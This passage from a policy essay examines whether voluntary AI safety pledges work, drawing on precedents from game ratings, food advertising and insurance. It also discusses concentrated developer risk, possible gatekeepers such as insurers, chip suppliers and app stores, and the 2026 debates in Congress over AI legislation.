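Gatekeepers have the best record of enforcing voluntary standards. Game publishers had their games rated because console makers and big shops insisted on it, and the same shops later turned away most teenagers who tried to buy games rated for older players.

Repeated outside measurement probably helped, but it was not enough alone. The FTC tested sales of films and music as often as games, and shops remained much laxer about music. Public scores can also help campaigners. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study of an index that has graded telecoms and technology companies since 2015. The study used internal documents and interviews with people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and found that the index gave social movements information they could use.

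A legal backstop applies to every firm in principle, but the record of the children's privacy law shows that somebody has to enforce it. A small private body can help, as CARU does by finding cases and passing them to the regulator.

Expulsion stops a bad firm from benefiting from a programme's good reputation, but the firm can keep operating outside it. Expulsion has more effect if customers or suppliers require membership.

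Nine cases can't show how much each of these features contributed, because the features often occurred together. Game shops, for example, faced gatekeepers' demands, undercover tests and hostile state legislators in the same decade.

### When one developer can dominate the risk

Harm from children's media adds up across many products. If half of the food companies stop advertising to children, children see fewer advertisements, even if the other half continue. But one careless developer might be enough to cause a severe AI accident.

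At least one developer has warned investors about this possibility. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned in its share-sale filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable danger in such a filing, so the warning doesn't indicate how likely a catastrophe is.

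An invented example shows how this affects coverage. Five careful developers each have a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and a sixth has a 5 percent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that none of the six causes a disaster that year is 0.99⁵ × 0.95, or 90.3 percent, which leaves a 9.7 percent chance of at least one.

| | Each of the five | The sixth | Chance of a disaster in a year |
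|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1% | 5% | 9.7% |
| The five halve their risk | 0.5% | 5% | 7.4% |
| Only the sixth halves its risk | 1% | 2.5% | 7.3% |
| The five remove their risk entirely | 0% | 5% | 5% |

A pledge signed by the five careful developers would cover 83 percent of the firms but only about half of the risk. Getting the sixth developer to halve its risk would reduce total risk slightly more than getting the other five to halve theirs.

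Partial coverage still helps, since the five careful developers can cut the total by more than two percentage points, but they can't get it below 5 percent, however careful they become. Also, a food company that advertises too much this year can do better next year, whereas a large enough AI disaster would leave no chance to correct the mistake.

This calculation assumes that the developers' risks are independent. If they share weaknesses, the worst performer matters even more. All six might have the same blind spot, so that one event would expose all of them. In the extreme case, the five would have a disaster only when the sixth had one too. The total risk would then be 5 percent. It would stay at 5 percent if the five halved their risk, but fall to 2.5 percent if the sixth did.

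Competition also links the developers. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that rivals can undercut a developer by spending less on safety, so when one developer weakens its standards, others have a reason to follow. Suppose the five halve their risk but slow down as a result, and the sixth rushes to overtake them. If rushing raised the sixth developer's risk from 5 to about 7.4 percent, the whole gain would disappear. Theft of a careful developer's model weights is another link.

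Nobody knows which developer is the sixth. The AI Safety Index grades what companies publish and do about safety, but risk also depends on how powerful their models are. A careful company with the most capable model could be more dangerous than a careless one that is two years behind, so the worst performer in a safety ranking is only a reasonable first guess.

### Fewer firms and harder tests

Frontier developers are easier to reach than the makers of children's apps because there are so few of them. The children's privacy law covers thousands of operators, far more than the FTC could inspect. The White House, by contrast, could gather the leaders of most of the top American AI companies in one meeting.

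A government can also single out one developer. In 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. It lifted the restrictions in June after the Commerce Department reviewed national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The controls did not depend on any pledge. But Anthropic had the best grade in the AI Safety Index, and American export controls cannot stop a Chinese company from releasing its own model.

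Downloadable models are harder to deal with than anything in children's media. A food company that breaks its promise can withdraw the commercial the next day, but a developer cannot take back a model that people have already copied, so the decision to release it has to be right the first time. In the 2023 White House pledge, companies promised to release model weights "only when intended" but, as Ee and O'Brien pointed out soon afterwards in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, didn't explain how they would decide. The pledge also didn't specify how red-teaming results would affect a release. The Seoul commitments partly filled the second gap by requiring companies to hold back a model whose risk was too high.

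DeepSeek and Alibaba, which both release models for download, signed neither the Seoul commitments nor the EU code. Apple and Google can keep a foreign company's children's app out of their stores, but no single store controls a model that anyone can copy and pass on. DeepSeek and Alibaba do answer to Chinese regulators, though the binding rules mostly concern what a model produces.

Severe risks are also much harder to test for than a shop's willingness to sell a game. The FTC sent in a teenager, and the cashier either sold the game or refused. Some AI promises are just as easy to check, such as a promise that a chatbot won't undress people in photographs or that a company will hire an auditor. But Anthropic's own long laboratory trial could not settle whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon.

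Even insurers lack the data to price AI risk. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, cites a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's insurance market, in which most answers about AI rested on "views and opinions rather than data". Known losses range from 812 Canadian dollars for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. These losses are so different in kind that they are little help in predicting the cost of the next one, and neither resembles a catastrophe.

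### Who could act as a gatekeeper for AI

Frontier developers need chips, computing power, customers and, if they want to sell to the public, a place in the app stores. Most would also like insurance. Companies that supply any of these could in theory insist on safety standards, as console makers insisted on age ratings.

Insurers have the longest history of doing this in other industries. Allen, of the think tank CSIS, argues that American building owners follow fire codes mainly because they could not get fire insurance otherwise. Car insurers paid for the institute whose crash-test ratings have influenced car design for decades. In both cases, insurers offered cover on condition that customers took precautions.

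Allen writes that, with AI, most of the insurance market is "regulating by withdrawal". More than 60 American insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from their policies, and state regulators have approved over 80 percent of such requests. One insurer proposed wording that excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A business that cannot get cover at any price has no insurance-related reason to become more careful. It may instead use less AI, or use it uninsured.

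A few specialists offer something closer to fire insurance. Beazley asks customers how they govern their use of AI before covering them, and Munich Re insures a mortgage-screening tool that it has evaluated itself. But these policies pay out at most $25 million to $50 million.

Most of this affects businesses that use AI more than the companies that build it. Allen reports that OpenAI can apparently get only about $300 million of cover, and that Anthropic agreed to pay its copyright settlement from its own funds. Anthropic also warns in its IPO filing that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

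These limits make insurers poorly suited to preventing catastrophes. An insurer that will pay at most $300 million has little financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost $1 billion or $1 trillion. A rich developer can also keep operating without insurance.

Insurers face adverse selection as well, since the businesses with the riskiest uses of AI have the most reason to buy a policy. Insurers would need the same independent testing that the AI pledges lack to tell these businesses apart from careful customers. Allen wants the federal government to help by sharing data on AI incidents and covering the largest losses, as it does for terrorism. Government coverage might bring insurers back, but it would also give them less reason to be strict about the worst outcomes.

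Chip and cloud companies have more direct power, because a frontier developer cannot train a model without computing capacity, but so far they have promised little. Nvidia's White House pledges require nothing of the developers that buy its chips, and neither White House pledge requires a cloud company to turn away a developer that lacks a safety framework. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing power and also build models, so they would be policing their competitors. Antitrust law limited what the chemical industry's association could do to rivals, and might cause difficulties here too.

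Large customers could demand an outside audit before they buy, much as chemical manufacturers audited their distributors. Some may do this privately. But Siemens uses models from Alibaba, which has no published safety framework, in its software, and Chinese open-weight models are widely used across the American economy. These customers seem to care more about price and performance. Customers also care mostly about harm to themselves, and a catastrophe would mainly hurt other people.

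App stores could refuse a chatbot whose developer has no safety framework. But their record on age ratings and nudify apps is not encouraging, since they have relied heavily on developers' own reports. They also have no control over models that people download elsewhere or that a developer uses only internally.

Developers can be gatekeepers for the companies that build on their models, as when OpenAI cut off the maker of the Kumma teddy bear. In the private sector, perhaps only OpenAI's suppliers of chips and computing have comparable power over it, and they have strong commercial reasons to keep it as a customer.

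### Do pledges lead to law or delay it?

Ee and O'Brien asked in 2023 whether the first White House pledge would become "a building block for or a blocker to regulation", and there is now evidence for both.

A voluntary promise lets companies try out a practice before anyone makes it compulsory. Wang and colleagues note that companies can test different approaches, pursue goals other than avoiding legal trouble, and use the same approach in countries with different laws. Four of the seven companies that signed in July 2023 founded the Frontier Model Forum five days later. The Forum has since published technical reports, partly to help members keep their commitments.

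Safety frameworks are the best example of a voluntary practice that became law. A few developers wrote them on their own initiative, the Seoul signatories promised to do the same, and California then required them from the largest developers. By then, legislators could see a dozen frameworks and knew that companies could write them, though they might have come up with the idea anyway.

Pledges can also outlast a change of government. In January 2025 President Trump revoked federal AI safety requirements from the Biden years, but Wang and colleagues point out that the companies' promises remained in place. The advantage is modest, because the companies can revise those promises whenever they like.

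Careful companies may even come to want regulation. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* that in November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model and asked for mandatory checks on AI. A company that has already paid for precautions gains if the law makes its competitors pay too, as DuPont did when it offered to give up CFCs. The request could still be sincere, and the public would also gain if the checks worked.

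The opposing argument is that a promise makes a law seem less urgent. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* presents an economic model in which the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. The games industry cited good compliance to oppose state laws, and the food industry's programme now cites its own results to oppose a bill in Congress.

Malhotra and colleagues found that modest programmes weaken support for strict rules only when nearly every company joins. If one frontier AI developer can account for most of the risk, a pledge needs nearly all developers to join, which is easier to achieve than in the food industry because there are so few of them. But a weak pledge is also most likely to take the place of a law when nearly all developers have joined.

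The events around the White House accord of 29 September 2026 show how hard it is to prove that a pledge caused a delay. Two weeks earlier, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal had pressed for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). By the morning of the signing, wider talks between the parties had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

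That same day, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his bill for an AI Safety Board without a formal vote. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that the bill would have required developers to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Senator Ted Cruz blocked the request. He said that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, that federal standards must also deal with the patchwork of state laws, and that Congress should not act hastily. He also said he was working with senators from both parties on a bill about catastrophic risks.

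None of those objections relied on the accord, so it probably did not decide the fate of Warner's bill, but it gave opponents of regulation something to offer instead. When asked about legislation, Speaker Mike Johnson made no commitment and praised the industry's "statement of principles". Senator Thom Tillis saw the meeting more as a first step in which companies would work out their own rules, which could lead to some form of certification. Senator Brian Schatz asked why anyone would trust companies to put safety first when they were about to hold some of the largest share sales in history.

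How much a delay matters depends on what the law would have achieved. In the invented example, a 9.7 percent yearly risk adds up to about 26 percent over three years. If a law halved every developer's risk from the start, the three-year risk would be about 14 percent. If the law only repeated the weak promises, the risk would stay at about 26 percent.

Passing a law too early also has drawbacks. Within three years of publishing its thresholds, Anthropic found some of them hard to apply, and a law that copied them in 2023 would have made them compulsory for everyone. Similarly, Duball reports Johnson saying that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force. This is a good reason to keep detailed tests out of a statute, but a weaker reason to have no statute. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets out the basic duties and leaves much of the detail to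 a separate code.
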